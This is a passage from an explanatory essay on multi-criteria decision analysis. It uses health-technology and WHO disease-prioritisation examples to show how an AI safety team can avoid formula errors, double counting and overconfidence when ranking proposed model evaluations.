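The same weights produce a less obvious error. A drug gains 0.086 for a major improvement in effectiveness and 0.074 if the existing treatments are poor. The model therefore gives almost the same score to a drug that barely improves on a treatment that doesn't work and a drug that greatly improves on one that does. This is an error because poor alternatives are a reason to value a new drug only if the new drug is better than they are.

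This fault is common. A review cited by Marsh and colleagues found that more than 40% of the models for deciding which treatments to pay for add the severity of a disease to the health gain from treating it. *Incorporating MCDA into HTA* (Marsh, Thokala and colleagues, 2018) examined four national or regional programmes and found the same possible problem in three, including those of Colombia and Ghana.

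Baltussen and Niessen (2006) say in *Priority setting of health interventions* that adding scores is appropriate if the criteria are preferentially independent, but their own example appears to break this condition. It adds points for cost-effectiveness, severity, diseases of the poor and age. Antiretroviral treatment for HIV gets 70 points, only 20 of them for cost-effectiveness. An HIV drug that did not work would score zero for cost-effectiveness but keep the other 50 points, so it would rank above plaster casts for simple fractures, which get 48.

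In *Treacle and smallpox*, Morton proposes two tests for such models. A model fails the treacle test, named after Venice treacle, a popular 17th-century plague remedy, if a completely ineffective treatment can outscore one that does patients some good. It fails the smallpox test if a treatment for a disease that nobody has can outscore one for a disease that people do have. The United Nations declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, but a vaccine against it would still earn points for the severity of the disease.

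Morton tried both on a published model that Wilson, Rees and Fordham had built for a local health body in England. The model scored four proposals on seven criteria, including effectiveness and need, which depended partly on how common the disease was.

| Proposal | Total score |
|---|---|
| Y, as published | 7.87 |
| W | 6.21 |
| Y, with need set to zero | 6.09 |
| X | 5.45 |
| Y, with need and effectiveness set to zero | 5.04 |
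| Z | 3.05 |

Option Y thus keeps 64% of its points even when it is an ineffective treatment for a disease that nobody has, and it still beats option Z. One could object that nobody would propose such a treatment, but Morton replies that a rule which gives absurd results in easy cases can't be trusted in hard ones.

### The two tests for AI evaluations

For an AI team, applying the treacle test means checking whether an evaluation that cannot inform any decision can outscore one that might, as it can in the biology quiz example.

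The smallpox test checks whether an evaluation for an impossible harm can outscore an evaluation for a possible one. Suppose someone proposes testing whether models can attack a banking system that every bank has retired. The team scores the harm 80 for severity and zero for likelihood. The evaluation scores 100 for being easy to build and 90 because the developer has promised to withhold any model that can carry out the attack. The weighted total is 32 + 0 + 20 + 18 = 70 points, more than any of the three useful evaluations.

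The smallpox test doesn't apply perfectly to emerging AI risks, because doctors know that smallpox has no cases, whereas an AI risk with no recorded cases may still be likely. The team should therefore give a likelihood of zero only when it has a reason why the harm can't occur, as with the retired banking system, and not just because an incident database is empty.

Morton's method of setting scores to zero is also quick to apply to real proposals. If nobody would act on the result of the cyberattack evaluation, its total falls only from 68 to 60. It then has the same total as the manipulation evaluation, which has a 70% chance of changing a decision.

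A team might try to fix this by giving more weight to the chance of changing a decision. If that weight rises from 0.2 to 0.26 and the others shrink in proportion, emotional dependence narrowly overtakes the quiz, by 67.1 points to 66.6. But a similar quiz about a more likely harm, with a likelihood of 90 instead of 60, would score about 72 and win again. In an additive model, a proposal that scores zero on one criterion can still earn a share of the maximum score equal to 1 minus that criterion's weight. The weight would therefore have to approach 1 to reliably stop such proposals from winning.

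### Multiplying the scores

The four criteria in the worked example have a natural formula. The severity scale starts at no harm, and the other three scores are chances. If the chance of changing a decision assumes a valid test, as before, the team can read all the scores as fractions and multiply them:

- Emotional dependence: 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.230
- Cyberattack assistance: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.154
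- Manipulation: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.126
- Biology quiz: 1 × 0.6 × 0 × 1 = 0

The quiz falls from first place to last, and the evaluation for emotional dependence ranks first. The multiplied score estimates the expected harm at stake in the decisions an evaluation would change. It overstates the harm the team would prevent, because a changed decision rarely prevents all of it. The overstatement won't change the ranking if the preventable share is about the same for each proposal.

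This formula has no weights, so the team's value judgements are now in the severity scores, where it decided that emotional dependence at its likely scale is half as bad as the cyberattacks. If the team squared the severity score to keep its extra weight on severity, cyberattack assistance would lead by 0.123 to 0.092. But squaring would make a harm that is twice as bad count four times as much, which the team never said it believed. If the team thinks the formula undervalues grave harms, it should revisit the severity scores.

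Multiplication requires every scale to have a true zero. A team using swing weighting can start its severity scale at the least severe harm on its list, if it sets the weights to match. But if it multiplied those scores, emotional dependence would drop from first place to joint last, because the mildest harm on the list gets a severity of zero. Ratings from 1 to 5 have the opposite problem, because their lowest level is 1 and so can't bring the product to zero.

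Products are also more sensitive to errors in low scores. If cyberattack assistance really has a 60% chance of changing a decision, not 40%, its additive total rises by four points, but its product rises by half, to 0.230, and ties with emotional dependence. Lowering the higher score for emotional dependence by the same amount, from 80% to 60%, would reduce its product by only a quarter. Experts can rarely tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance, yet confusing the two doubles or halves the product.

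Errors in the same direction also compound when scores are multiplied. Someone who overrates a favourite proposal by 20% on all four criteria raises its additive total by 20% but roughly doubles its product (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). A single mistaken zero eliminates a proposal. This sensitivity is a serious drawback when experts are guessing, but much of it reflects real uncertainty about whether a test will be worth building, which the additive total does not show.

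### Other ways to repair the model

**Restructuring the criteria.** Morton gives the example of someone choosing a home who wants to run or swim each morning. A pool nearby is unimportant if there is a park nearby, so the buyer should replace both criteria with one, closeness to exercise facilities. In the worked example, merging the last two criteria put emotional dependence first, but the quiz scored 52 points, two more than manipulation. To pass the treacle test, the team would have to merge all four criteria, and the merged criterion would be the product.

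Merged criteria can become too broad for people to judge. Deutsch and Malmborg (1982) give an example with eight criteria and five dependent pairs. Because the pairs overlap, five of the criteria must be merged into one group to make the groups fully independent, and people may be unable to rank options on all five at once. An expert asked directly for "expected harm at stake" would have the same difficulty. It is easier to estimate the parts and multiply them in a spreadsheet.

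**Using a general multiplicative or multilinear model.** The term "multiplicative" can mislead, because the standard textbook model is not a simple product. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, sets out the general form. For two criteria, it comes to

V = k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)v₁v₂

where the *k*s are constants that people supply and the scores run from 0 to 1. If the constants sum to 1, the last term vanishes and the model is additive. If both are 0.2, a proposal with perfect severity and no chance of changing a decision scores 0.2, while one with 0.3 on both criteria scores only 0.174. This model fails the treacle test. It becomes a simple product, and passes, only when both constants are zero, meaning that neither criterion has any value without the other.

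According to Keeney, the general form requires people to answer no more questions than the additive model does. A multilinear model is more flexible because it allows a separate interaction for every combination of criteria, but it takes much more work. Keeney describes one that the researchers Yntema and Klem built from the judgements of 20 US Air Force pilots about how safe it was to land with different cloud ceilings, visibility and remaining fuel. These three criteria required eight constants, and each added criterion would double the number. Yntema and Klem checked the model against each pilot's choices within 40 pairs of situations and found the results satisfactory, but a team of six choosing one evaluation is unlikely to do this much work.

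Often a simpler mixture is enough, in which the team adds considerations that can make up for one another and multiplies those that are worthless alone. For example, the team can add deaths, economic losses and damage to elections into a severity score, then multiply it by the three chances. It can also include secondary considerations as multipliers. Morton notes that paying up to £50,000 instead of £30,000 for the same health gain at the end of life amounts to multiplying that gain by 5/3. An institute that wanted to favour risks the public worries about could likewise multiply their scores by 5/3, and a useless test would still score zero.

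**Setting minimum requirements.** A team can also keep the additive model but exclude any proposal that scores below a set minimum on an essential criterion. Oliveira and colleagues suggest exploring this combination. If every evaluation must have at least a 20% chance of changing a decision, the quiz is excluded. The team only needs to know whether each proposal meets the minimum, so it can use this method when its estimates are too rough to multiply.

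However, the level of the bar can decide the winner. At 20%, cyberattack assistance comes first with 68 points. At 50%, it is excluded too, and emotional dependence wins with 66. The bar also doesn't change how proposals that barely pass are scored, so a quiz with exactly a 20% chance of changing a decision would pass the lower bar and win with 76 points.

| Evaluation | Added | Two criteria merged, then added | Minimum of 20%, then added | All four multiplied |
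|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack assistance | 68 | 57.6 | 68 | 0.154 |
| Manipulation | 60 | 50 | 60 | 0.126 |
| Emotional dependence | 66 | 59.6 | 66 | 0.230 |
| Biology quiz | 72 | 52 | Excluded | 0 |

For these four criteria, multiplying the scores is the best choice because it follows from what the scores mean. A minimum requirement is a reasonable substitute when a team has only ratings, or when its experts can't estimate a chance even roughly. Adding may also be good enough for a shortlist. Keeney notes that a simple model can be a good approximation even when its assumptions don't hold exactly. If the remaining proposals have similar scores on every criterion, a sum with suitable weights will rank them much as the product does. The proposals in the worked example are not that similar, since their chance of changing a decision ranges from zero to 80%.

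### Whether discussion can catch the errors

Many people who use additive models know about these problems and accept them. Iskrov and colleagues acknowledge that their model for rare-disease drugs doesn't meet the independence condition, which they consider unfeasible in health policy. They also argue that more sophisticated methods burden participants, and that simple addition is close to how people usually combine considerations. Supporters of EVIDEM rely on a committee that discusses the scores and can reject a ranking that makes no sense.

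Marsh and colleagues doubt that discussion can make up for a formula whose assumptions are false, though they know of no research that has tested this. They also reject the argument that such a formula is practical, since they see nothing practical about a model that favours a treatment with no health gain. They think analysts should challenge how decision makers think and help them work out how their objectives interact. The arithmetic is hardly an obstacle, since, as Morton points out, the additive model already involves multiplication and anyone who has finished primary school can multiply scores.

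Iskrov and colleagues' case for adding scores is stronger against a multilinear model with 16 constants than against a simple product. A simple product needs no weights, so it may take participants less work than addition. However, it requires estimates on scales with true zeros, which can be harder to give than ratings.

The team would probably notice the problem with the biology quiz in discussion, because everyone knows the models will pass it. Without the quiz, the additive table ranks cyberattack assistance first, two points ahead of emotional dependence. That order would seem reasonable, so nobody would have a reason to question it. But when the same scores are multiplied, the result for emotional dependence is one and a half times as large as the result for cyberattack assistance.

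## Counting the same thing twice

Multiplying the scores helps when the value of one criterion depends on another, but it doesn't help with double counting, where overlapping criteria count the same consideration more than once. If a team scores severity twice under different names, a sum gives severity extra weight and a product squares it.

### Overlap, correlation and dependence

Two criteria overlap when they share some of their meaning. Cost-effectiveness is the extra cost of a treatment divided by the extra health it brings, so it overlaps with cost by definition. Suppose a drug costs $20,000 more than the existing treatment and adds half a year of healthy life, so the extra cost is $40,000 per healthy year. If the manufacturer cuts the extra cost to $10,000, the drug scores better on both cost and cost-effectiveness, and a model that includes both criteria counts one price cut twice.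 An AI team would make the same mistake if it scored severity and likelihood and then added an "overall risk" rating from a published ranking.

Overlap is different from correlation, which is only a pattern in the scores, though people often confuse the two. In the worked example, severity and the chance of changing a decision have a strong negative correlation, but they clearly mean different things and might be uncorrelated on next year's list. Overlapping criteria can also have a low correlation. For example, cost may be only weakly correlated with cost-effectiveness if some expensive drugs work very well and others barely work. A team therefore can't rely on correlations to find overlap, although a very high one is a good reason to reread the definitions.

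Preferential dependence differs from double counting. Severity and likelihood are preferentially dependent but measure different things, so the team should keep both and multiply them.

A team can check two criteria for overlap by imagining a change in one and asking whether the other must change by definition. If an attack turned out to kill twice as many people, its severity and its "catastrophic potential" would both have to rise, but its likelihood could stay the same.

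### A fifth criterion in the worked example

Suppose the team weights its four criteria equally. Someone worries that the list neglects the worst disasters and proposes "catastrophic potential" as a fifth. Everyone gives each proposal the same score on the new criterion as on severity, and the team again weights all the criteria equally.

| Evaluation | Four criteria | Five criteria |
|---|---|---|
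| Cyberattack assistance | 65 | 68 |
| Manipulation | 60 | 60 |
| Emotional dependence | 72.5 | 66 |
| Biology quiz | 65 | 72 |

Emotional dependence falls from first place to third and the quiz takes the lead, although the team has learned nothing new about the proposals.

The totals in the last column match those in the original worked example because the weights are the same. Severity has two of the five equal shares, or 0.4, and each of the other criteria has 0.2. A reader can't tell from the totals whether the team decided that the severity swing was worth twice as much as each of the others or doubled its weight by accident. In general, if a team has *n* equally weighted criteria and enters one of them *k* times, that criterion's share is k/(n + k − 1). Entering severity a third time under another name would raise its share to half.

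Double counting differs from splitting bias, in which people give a divided criterion too much weight even if its parts don't overlap. In principle, careful weighting could correct for it, since a criterion that adds nothing to severity should get a weight of zero. Marsh and colleagues discuss a medical model that scores both a treatment's effectiveness and patients' own reports of their health. The weight on the patients' reports should cover only what effectiveness doesn't capture. They think asking people for such weights would make a hard task considerably harder.

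Double counting doesn't always change the ranking. In *Adaptation and Evaluation of a Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Model for Lyme Disease*, Aenishaenslin, Gern and colleagues (2015) adapted a Quebec model for choosing ways to prevent this tick-borne infection for use in Switzerland. The original had 12 criteria, including the reduction in human cases. The nine Swiss participants added four more, including the reduction in disseminated cases, where the infection has spread through the body. The model already counted these among the human cases. The researchers ranked 13 interventions with and without the four new criteria and found no significant change in the order.

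This is weak reassurance for an AI team. The overlapping criterion was only one of 16, and a duplicate has much more influence in a model with four or five. Each participant had a fixed 100 points to divide, so some may have given less to each criterion about human cases. The researchers also added all four criteria at once and compared the interventions in pairs instead of using a simple sum, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the overlap.

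### How common the fault is in medicine

*Assessing the Value of Healthcare Interventions Using Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (Marsh, Lanitis and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 40 studies and found 41 examples of MCDA. Over 40% of the models designed to support coverage or reimbursement decisions included cost-effectiveness alongside separate criteria for cost or effect. Only some of the 41 examples concerned these decisions, so the percentage describes a small number of models. The review also reports a similar figure for models that add severity to health gain, but that figure concerns preferential dependence rather than double counting.

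Models for orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, have the same fault. Baran-Kooiker, Czech and Kooiker reviewed 29 publications in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs* (2018) and found three models that used cost-effectiveness, all with overlapping criteria. The Bulgarian model by Iskrov and colleagues scores clinical effectiveness, health benefits and cost-effectiveness, so a more effective drug can gain points three times. A Dutch model scores effectiveness, cost-effectiveness, the effect on the budget and the yearly cost per patient, so a price rise would count against a drug on the last three.

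Another of their examples is harder to classify. A drug for a rare disease may get a high score for rarity and another for its small effect on the budget, because few patients need it. These are two separate reasons to favour the drug if decision makers value rarity out of fairness to patients whom drug companies neglect, but one reason counted twice if they value it because treating a few people is cheap. Baran-Kooiker and colleagues accept that a team may want to favour rare diseases in this way, but say it should make this clear to the scorers.

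Two larger reviews have appeared since 2014, but neither gives a new count of how many studies double-counted. Oliveira and colleagues recorded whether researchers had discussed overlap between their criteria, but not whether the criteria actually overlapped. Most researchers had not discussed overlap fully. Only one of the 46 applications reviewed reported using a non-additive model, so any overlap was nearly always added into the total score.

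*The Use of Multicriteria Decision Analysis to Support Decision Making in Healthcare* (Gongora-Salazar, Rocks and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 219 MCDA studies published up to November 2020. Over a third used more than five criteria, which the reviewers say raises the risk of overlap. Only 9% dealt with uncertainty about the model's structure, such as which criteria to include. Most researchers whose criteria overlapped would therefore not have found out whether the overlap affected their results.

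### The 2018 dispute

Experts also disagree about what counts as overlap. In *Does MCDA Trump CEA?*, Campillo-Artero, Puig-Junoy and Culyer (2018) defended cost-effectiveness analysis (CEA) against claims that MCDA was superior. They called scoring both cost and cost-effectiveness "a serious case of double counting".

One of the sets of criteria they criticised was EVIDEM, which was used in the German appraisal of a heart sensor. Its designers had recognised by 2017 that cost-effectiveness repeats data from other criteria. But according to Campillo-Artero and colleagues, the designers still combined spending with opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the same resources. EVIDEM's benefit categories include "comparative outcomes" and "type of benefit", which are vague enough for the same improvement to fit into both.

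The editorial also criticised Angelis and Kanavos's Advance Value Framework, which combines disease burden, therapeutic impact, safety, innovation and socio-economic impact. Campillo-Artero and colleagues saw a clear risk of double counting and a lack of independence among these criteria.

Angelis and Kanavos (2018) published a comment on the editorial, and *Authors' Reply to Angelis and Kanavos* (2018) followed that November. The reply says that the comment misunderstood the point about double counting and brought in statistical independence and preference independence, neither of which the editorial had mentioned. The editorial's objection was to blurred definitions, which make overlap more likely.

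Campillo-Artero and colleagues are right that these are different issues, because uncorrelated scores would not show that two criteria differ in meaning. But they invited the confusion in their editorial by complaining about a lack of "independence" without saying which kind. Some of their examples are also debatable. A drug that gets people back to work improves both their health and the economy. If socio-economic impact covers only the work regained, the model counts two real benefits that tend to occur together, but if it also includes the value of being healthier, the model counts health twice.

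An AI team could have the same argument about "severity" and "impact on society". It can settle the argument by listing which harms belong under each criterion before anyone starts scoring.

### When the risks themselves overlap

Double counting can also arise from the list of risks. In the Delphi study led from MIT, the experts rated "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" as separate risks. The weapons category covers people who deliberately use AI to attack. The capabilities category covers harm from the abilities themselves, whether through misuse, accident or an AI system pursuing the wrong goals. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the two overlap in practice, and both definitions mention weapons and cyber capabilities. An expert could therefore have had the same attack in mind when rating both.

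The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 21.5% for capabilities and 21.0% for weapons. Taken at face value, the chance for a merged category would be 21.5% if every weapons catastrophe were also a capabilities catastrophe, and 42.5% if the two never coincided. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for joint probabilities, and they expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated, so a team can't simply add the two figures.

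Splitting a risk can also divide its support. When the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the highest share. Disinformation and influence got 22.1%, and the loss of consensus reality, in which people no longer share a common picture of the facts, got 21.6%. Between 22.1% and 43.7% of the experts chose at least one of these two, depending on how many chose both, so a combined risk could have come first. But merging weapons and cyberattacks with dangerous capabilities, which also got 21.6%, would give a share between 26.8% and 48.4%. To compare merged categories, a team needs to count how many experts chose at least one risk in each.

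With estimates of harm, by contrast, a broad category has an advantage because its total includes the harm from everything inside it. Suppose a "weapons" category has an expected harm of 40 units, 10 from each of four separate threats, and a rival risk has 20. The category ranks above the rival, but each threat on its own ranks below the rival. An evaluation that covers only one of the threats should get credit for 10 units, not 40.

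Some evaluations do inform decisions about several risks. Saeri and colleagues point out that a single model can enable cyberattacks, generate disinformation and speed up weapons development, so a safeguard on the model could reduce several risks. Similarly, a test of whether a model can break into computer systems could inform decisions about both criminals using the model and the model escaping its developer's control.

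The team should count both harms. In the worked example, cyberattack assistance has a multiplied score of 0.154 for criminal attacks. Suppose the team gives an escape a severity of 1, a likelihood of 0.3 and a 0.5 chance that the result changes a decision. With the same 0.6 chance of a valid test, this adds 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09. The total is then 0.244, slightly higher than the 0.230 for emotional dependence. The team can defend this total because the two harms are distinct.

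But if the team counted the criminal attacks once under "weapons and cyberattacks" and again under "dangerous capabilities", the score would be 0.307 and the lead would be false. To avoid this, the team can list the specific harms each evaluation addresses and check that each harm appears only once.

Proposals can overlap too, which matters if the team can build more than one. Two similar cyberattack evaluations might rank first and second, but once the team has built one, the other is less likely to change a decision. The team should choose the first evaluation, then rescore the others as if it already existed.

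### Removing the overlap

According to Marsh and colleagues, good-practice guidance is to remove or redefine some of the criteria. The team can drop an exact duplicate, such as "catastrophic potential". With a composite, such as "overall risk", the team can keep either the composite or its parts. For AI evaluations the parts are usually more useful, because people can check them separately and multiply them.

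Redefining the criteria works when each one includes something the team wants to keep. On the severity scale from the Delphi study, for example, one criterion could cover expected harm from the four lower levels, and the other could cover the chance of reaching the catastrophic level. No outcome would then count under both. If the team only wants catastrophes to matter more, it can keep a single severity criterion and give the top level a higher value. Either way, it has to ask for the weights again.

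If some overlap is unavoidable, the team can run the analysis more than once, each time with only one of the overlapping criteria. Suppose catastrophic potential is no longer an exact copy of severity. The team scores it 60 for cyberattack assistance, 30 for manipulation, 0 for emotional dependence and 100 for the quiz. With equal weights in each run, the totals are:

| Evaluation | Severity only | Catastrophic potential only | Both |
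|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack assistance | 65 | 60 | 64 |
| Manipulation | 60 | 52.5 | 54 |
| Emotional dependence | 72.5 | 62.5 | 58 |
| Biology quiz | 65 | 65 | 72 |

The quiz ranks first in the second run because an additive model still gives points to a useless test, and removing the overlap can't fix that. Among the other three, emotional dependence ranks first whichever of the two overlapping criteria the team uses. Cyberattack assistance ranks above it only when the model includes both, because emotional dependence then loses points twice for doing less damage.

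## Uncertainty and risks nobody has listed

Even after a team removes the overlap from its criteria, its weights and scores are still partly guesses. A sensitivity analysis shows how much those guesses can change before the ranking does, but it doesn't account for risks missing from the list. The World Health Organization (WHO) has faced both problems in deciding which emerging diseases most urgently need research.

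### Changing one number at a time

A one-way sensitivity analysis changes a single input and leaves the others alone. Weights are a slight exception because they must sum to 1, so when one rises the rest have to fall. Suppose severity in the worked example has a weight of *w* and the other three criteria share the remainder equally. The totals are then:

- Cyberattack assistance: 60 + 20*w*
- Manipulation: 60
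- Emotional dependence: 83.3 − 43.3*w*
- Biology quiz: 53.3 + 46.7*w*

| Weight of severity | First place with the quiz | First place without the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Emotional dependence | Emotional dependence |
| 0.33 to 0.37 | Biology quiz | Emotional dependence |
| Above 0.37 | Biology quiz | Cyberattack assistance |

The team's weight of 0.4 is close to both points where the leader changes. It would fall to 0.37 if the team rated each of the other swings at 57 points instead of 50, with severity still at 100, and few people could say with confidence whether they meant 50 or 57.

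The quiz ranks first because of a fault in the formula. Changing the weight of severity doesn't test the formula, so the quiz's lead in the table at every weight above one third doesn't show that its lead is robust.

The team can vary the scores in the same way. With the original weights, cyberattack assistance loses its two-point lead over emotional dependence if the severity score for emotional dependence rises from 40 to 45, or if the likelihood score for cyberattacks falls from 80 to 70. Manipulation would need 20 more points for severity, or 40 more for likelihood, to tie with cyberattack assistance. Another week of research is therefore more likely to change the choice if the team spends it on the top two proposals.

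### Changing everything at once

Several inputs can be wrong at once. A probabilistic sensitivity analysis accounts for this by replacing each uncertain input with a range of possible values and their probabilities. A computer draws a value for each of these inputs, recalculates each option's total, repeats this thousands of times and counts how often each option comes first.

With uncertain scores, the simplest case doesn't need a computer. If the errors in an option's scores are independent, the variance of its total (the square of its standard deviation, σ) is

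σ²(total) = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + … + wₙ²σₙ²

Suppose every score in the worked example has a standard deviation of 10 points. Each total then has a variance of (0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04) × 100 = 28. The gap between two totals has twice that variance, so its standard deviation is about 7.5 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, cyberattack assistance would stay ahead of emotional dependence in about 61% of runs.

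Errors are rarely independent, because an expert alarmed by a risk may overrate it on several criteria. If the errors within each proposal have a correlation of 0.5, the figure falls to 57%.

The team can also draw the weights at random, but it has to decide which weights are plausible. Suppose the weight of severity is equally likely to be anything from 0.3 to 0.5, the other criteria share the rest equally, and the quiz is excluded. Cyberattack assistance then ranks first in 66% of draws. If the team instead treats every possible set of four weights as equally likely, emotional dependence ranks first in 73% of draws, cyberattack assistance in 26% and manipulation in 1%. The second assumption ignores everything people said during swing weighting, though it may look more neutral.

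In *Probabilistic Inversion in Priority Setting of Emerging Zoonoses*, Kurowicka, Bucura and colleagues (2010) had experts rank scenarios by severity, then worked backwards to the distribution of weights that best reproduced those rankings. An AI panel could rank a dozen invented proposals in the same way, which would show how much its members' weights vary without asking anyone to put a number on them.

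### How WHO ranked diseases in 2017

In 2015, WHO's member states asked it for a plan to speed up research on epidemics. The resulting programme, the R&D Blueprint, focuses on severe emerging diseases that could cause a public health emergency and that lack vaccines, treatments or diagnostic tests. A panel drew up a first list at an informal meeting that year. WHO then developed a more formal method, and 24 experts applied it in Geneva in January 2017.

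*World Health Organization Methodology to Prioritize Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Si Mehand, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes how the panel cut 18 diseases to 13. The panel kept those already on the 2015 list and chose among the others by quickly rating each from 0 to 1,000 for how well it fitted the programme. The experts rated them twice, with a discussion in between.

WHO's *2017 Annual review of diseases prioritized under the Research and Development Blueprint* (2017) reports that the discussion changed some ratings considerably. The average for plague rose from 361 to 489, while dengue fell from 361 to 267. The average for Chandipura virus disease stayed at 350, but the share of experts who rated it above 500 rose from 11% to 33%, so disagreement grew without changing the average.

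The WHO panel considered more than ratings when it chose which diseases advanced. It dropped yellow fever and dengue because both already had large international programmes. Hantavirus diseases, which someone proposed during the discussion, advanced without a rating. The panel set aside seven other diseases, including Chandipura, because scientists understood them too poorly, though WHO recommended basic research on them. An AI team that set aside poorly understood risks would exclude many of the emerging risks that most need testing.

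The panel then scored the 13 diseases with the analytic hierarchy process, using weights from a separate group of experts. For each of 39 statements, such as that a disease causes high mortality, every expert placed the diseases on a scale from 0 to 10. Only the differences between diseases counted, so placing two diseases at 3 and 5 had the same effect as placing them at 7 and 9.

According to a technical appendix to *World Health Organization Methodology to Prioritize Emerging Infectious Diseases*, WHO turned these differences into the ratios the method needs by adding 1, so a disease placed two points above another counted as three times as important on that statement. This rule itself creates some inconsistency. If disease A is two points above B, and B is two points above C, A should count nine times as much as C, but the rule gives five. If nobody on the panel could place a disease,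 WHO treated it as equal to each of the others on that statement. This tends to give a disease a middling score just because nobody knows anything about it.

The scores clearly separated only the top of the list. Si Mehand and colleagues report that six diseases stood out and the panel quickly agreed to include them: Ebola, Marburg, Zika, Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). WHO's meeting report lists only five and puts Crimean-Congo fever among the diseases that needed more discussion.

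For many of the other diseases, the experts disagreed so much that the ranges around the totals overlapped, and the panel decided it couldn't rank them directly from the scores. WHO adds that the ranges may be too narrow, because the calculation didn't fully allow for errors that occur together.

The panel settled the remaining places in a further Delphi round. After much debate, it removed plague because several countermeasures existed and more were in development. It also removed hantavirus diseases, which members thought posed less of a risk. The final list had nine unranked entries, some of which grouped related diseases.

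### What WHO's tests could show

When WHO tested the ranking with equal weights, only Lassa fever and Rift Valley fever changed places. Raising each weight by 20% made no notable difference. Removing or doubling the most heavily weighted criteria changed the scores much more than the order. WHO also ran the experts' answers through another tool, SMART Vaccines, and got the same three groups of diseases.

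The availability of medical countermeasures carried a high weight, but the ranking barely changed when WHO removed the criterion or doubled its weight. Si Mehand and colleagues think this is because the programme only considers diseases with few or no countermeasures, so the candidates all scored much the same. In 2018, WHO made the criterion a screening condition and asked experts for new weights. AI evaluators may find that "no good test exists" is likewise a sensible condition for shortlisting proposals but of little use for ranking them.

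All of these tests reused the same experts' answers, so they are less reassuring than they look. The diseases with the most support had all caused major outbreaks in recent years, and panel members suspected recall bias, the tendency to overrate whatever comes easily to mind. If experts overrate Ebola on most of the statements, it will stay near the top however the statements are weighted. For the next review, WHO widened the group of experts who proposed diseases and had specialists write a background summary of each candidate. A panel ranking AI risks soon after the Hugging Face breach could have the same bias, and changing the weights on its criteria wouldn't reveal it.

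When WHO tested the weights, it also left the model's structure unchanged. In *A critical analysis of multi-criteria models for the prioritisation of health threats*, Montibeller, Patel and del Rio Vilas (2019) examined how a flawed structure can affect results. They compared the modelling choices in health-threat rankings with good practice, then simulated the effects of poor choices on two published studies. The results varied so much that the ranking of the threats and the resulting policy advice changed. The researchers also found that such models often lacked a clear MCDA framework, despite drawing on strong health expertise.

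This doesn't contradict WHO's findings, because a ranking can stay the same when the weights change and still depend on the formula, as the quiz's lead does.

WHO's model may have a structural weakness too. It adds severity and transmission together, but how deadly a disease is matters more if the disease can spread. *The WHO R&D Blueprint* (Si Mehand, Al-Shorbaji and colleagues, 2018) nevertheless states that the revised criteria are preferentially independent. A team that wants to know whether its ranking is stable should therefore try a different formula and set of criteria, as well as different weights.

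### Disease X

None of these tests can find a disease missing from the list. To allow for such diseases, the 2017 list included a clause covering any disease that WHO's procedure for assessing new diseases might identify. In February 2018, WHO replaced the clause with an entry called "Disease X", alongside Ebola and Zika.

Disease X stands for the possibility that a pathogen not yet known to cause human disease could start a serious international epidemic. According to Si Mehand and colleagues, the term also covers a known pathogen that has changed, for example by spreading more easily. The panel didn't score Disease X. The purpose of Disease X was to encourage research that would be useful against many diseases, including unknown ones.

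Scores also had less influence on the rest of the list than in 2017. WHO's *2018 Annual review of diseases prioritized under the Research and Development Blueprint* (2018) explains that the panel scored 11 diseases, found again that it couldn't rank them directly, and used the results only to choose the four lowest-scoring diseases for more discussion. The panel kept Rift Valley fever on the list but left off the other three, including severe fever with thrombocytopenia syndrome, a viral disease that had been on the 2017 list.

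That meeting also removed a broad coronavirus entry from the main list, a decision that looks worse in hindsight. The 2017 list had included "other highly pathogenic coronaviral diseases", with SARS as an example, partly because new coronaviruses might emerge. The 2018 panel preferred to name specific diseases, so it kept MERS and SARS and moved other dangerous coronaviruses to a secondary group that needed further research. COVID-19 appeared less than two years later. Disease X covered it in principle, but researchers can't use a placeholder to decide which viruses to study. It's unclear whether the change of wording prevented any useful work, since MERS and SARS were still on the list.

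### From diseases to families

In 2024 WHO returned to assessing families of pathogens, on a much larger scale. Over 200 scientists from 54 countries reviewed 1,652 pathogens, in 28 viral families and one group of bacteria. *Pathogens Prioritization* (2024) explains the change by comparing researchers to someone looking for lost keys under a streetlight. They study the pathogens they have good data on, but the next pandemic may come from one that they lack good data on.

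WHO now recommends some research on every family of pathogens, even those that seem to pose little risk. For product development, it names priority pathogens, which are known threats, and prototype pathogens, which represent their families so that researchers who develop a vaccine or drug for one can adapt it for its relatives. WHO also still keeps a placeholder for unknown threats, now called Pathogen X, and lists candidates for it in many of the viral families.

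Scores informed the recommendations but did not determine them. Experts on each pathogen family rated each pathogen's risk from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), considering transmission, virulence and countermeasures together, or answered that there weren't enough data. They saw anonymous summaries of the group's answers, could revise their own, and then agreed on recommendations in meetings. The report doesn't describe any criteria weights or a weighted total.

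The ratings also provided a check on the meetings. They showed that the family groups had left out a few pathogens that scored about as high as recommended ones. A central committee reconsidered these in May 2024 before settling the final list.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What experts scored or rated | 13 diseases | 11 diseases | Pathogens within each family |
| Weighted total | Yes | Yes | None described |
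| Main use of the results | Identify the clear leaders | Pick out the four lowest for discussion | Inform discussion and check for omissions |
| Unknown threats | A clause for newly identified diseases | Disease X | Pathogen X, with candidates in many families |

The number of pathogens may have been one reason for the change. Assessing all 1,652 against the 39 statements from 2017 would have required each expert to give more than 64,000 answers.

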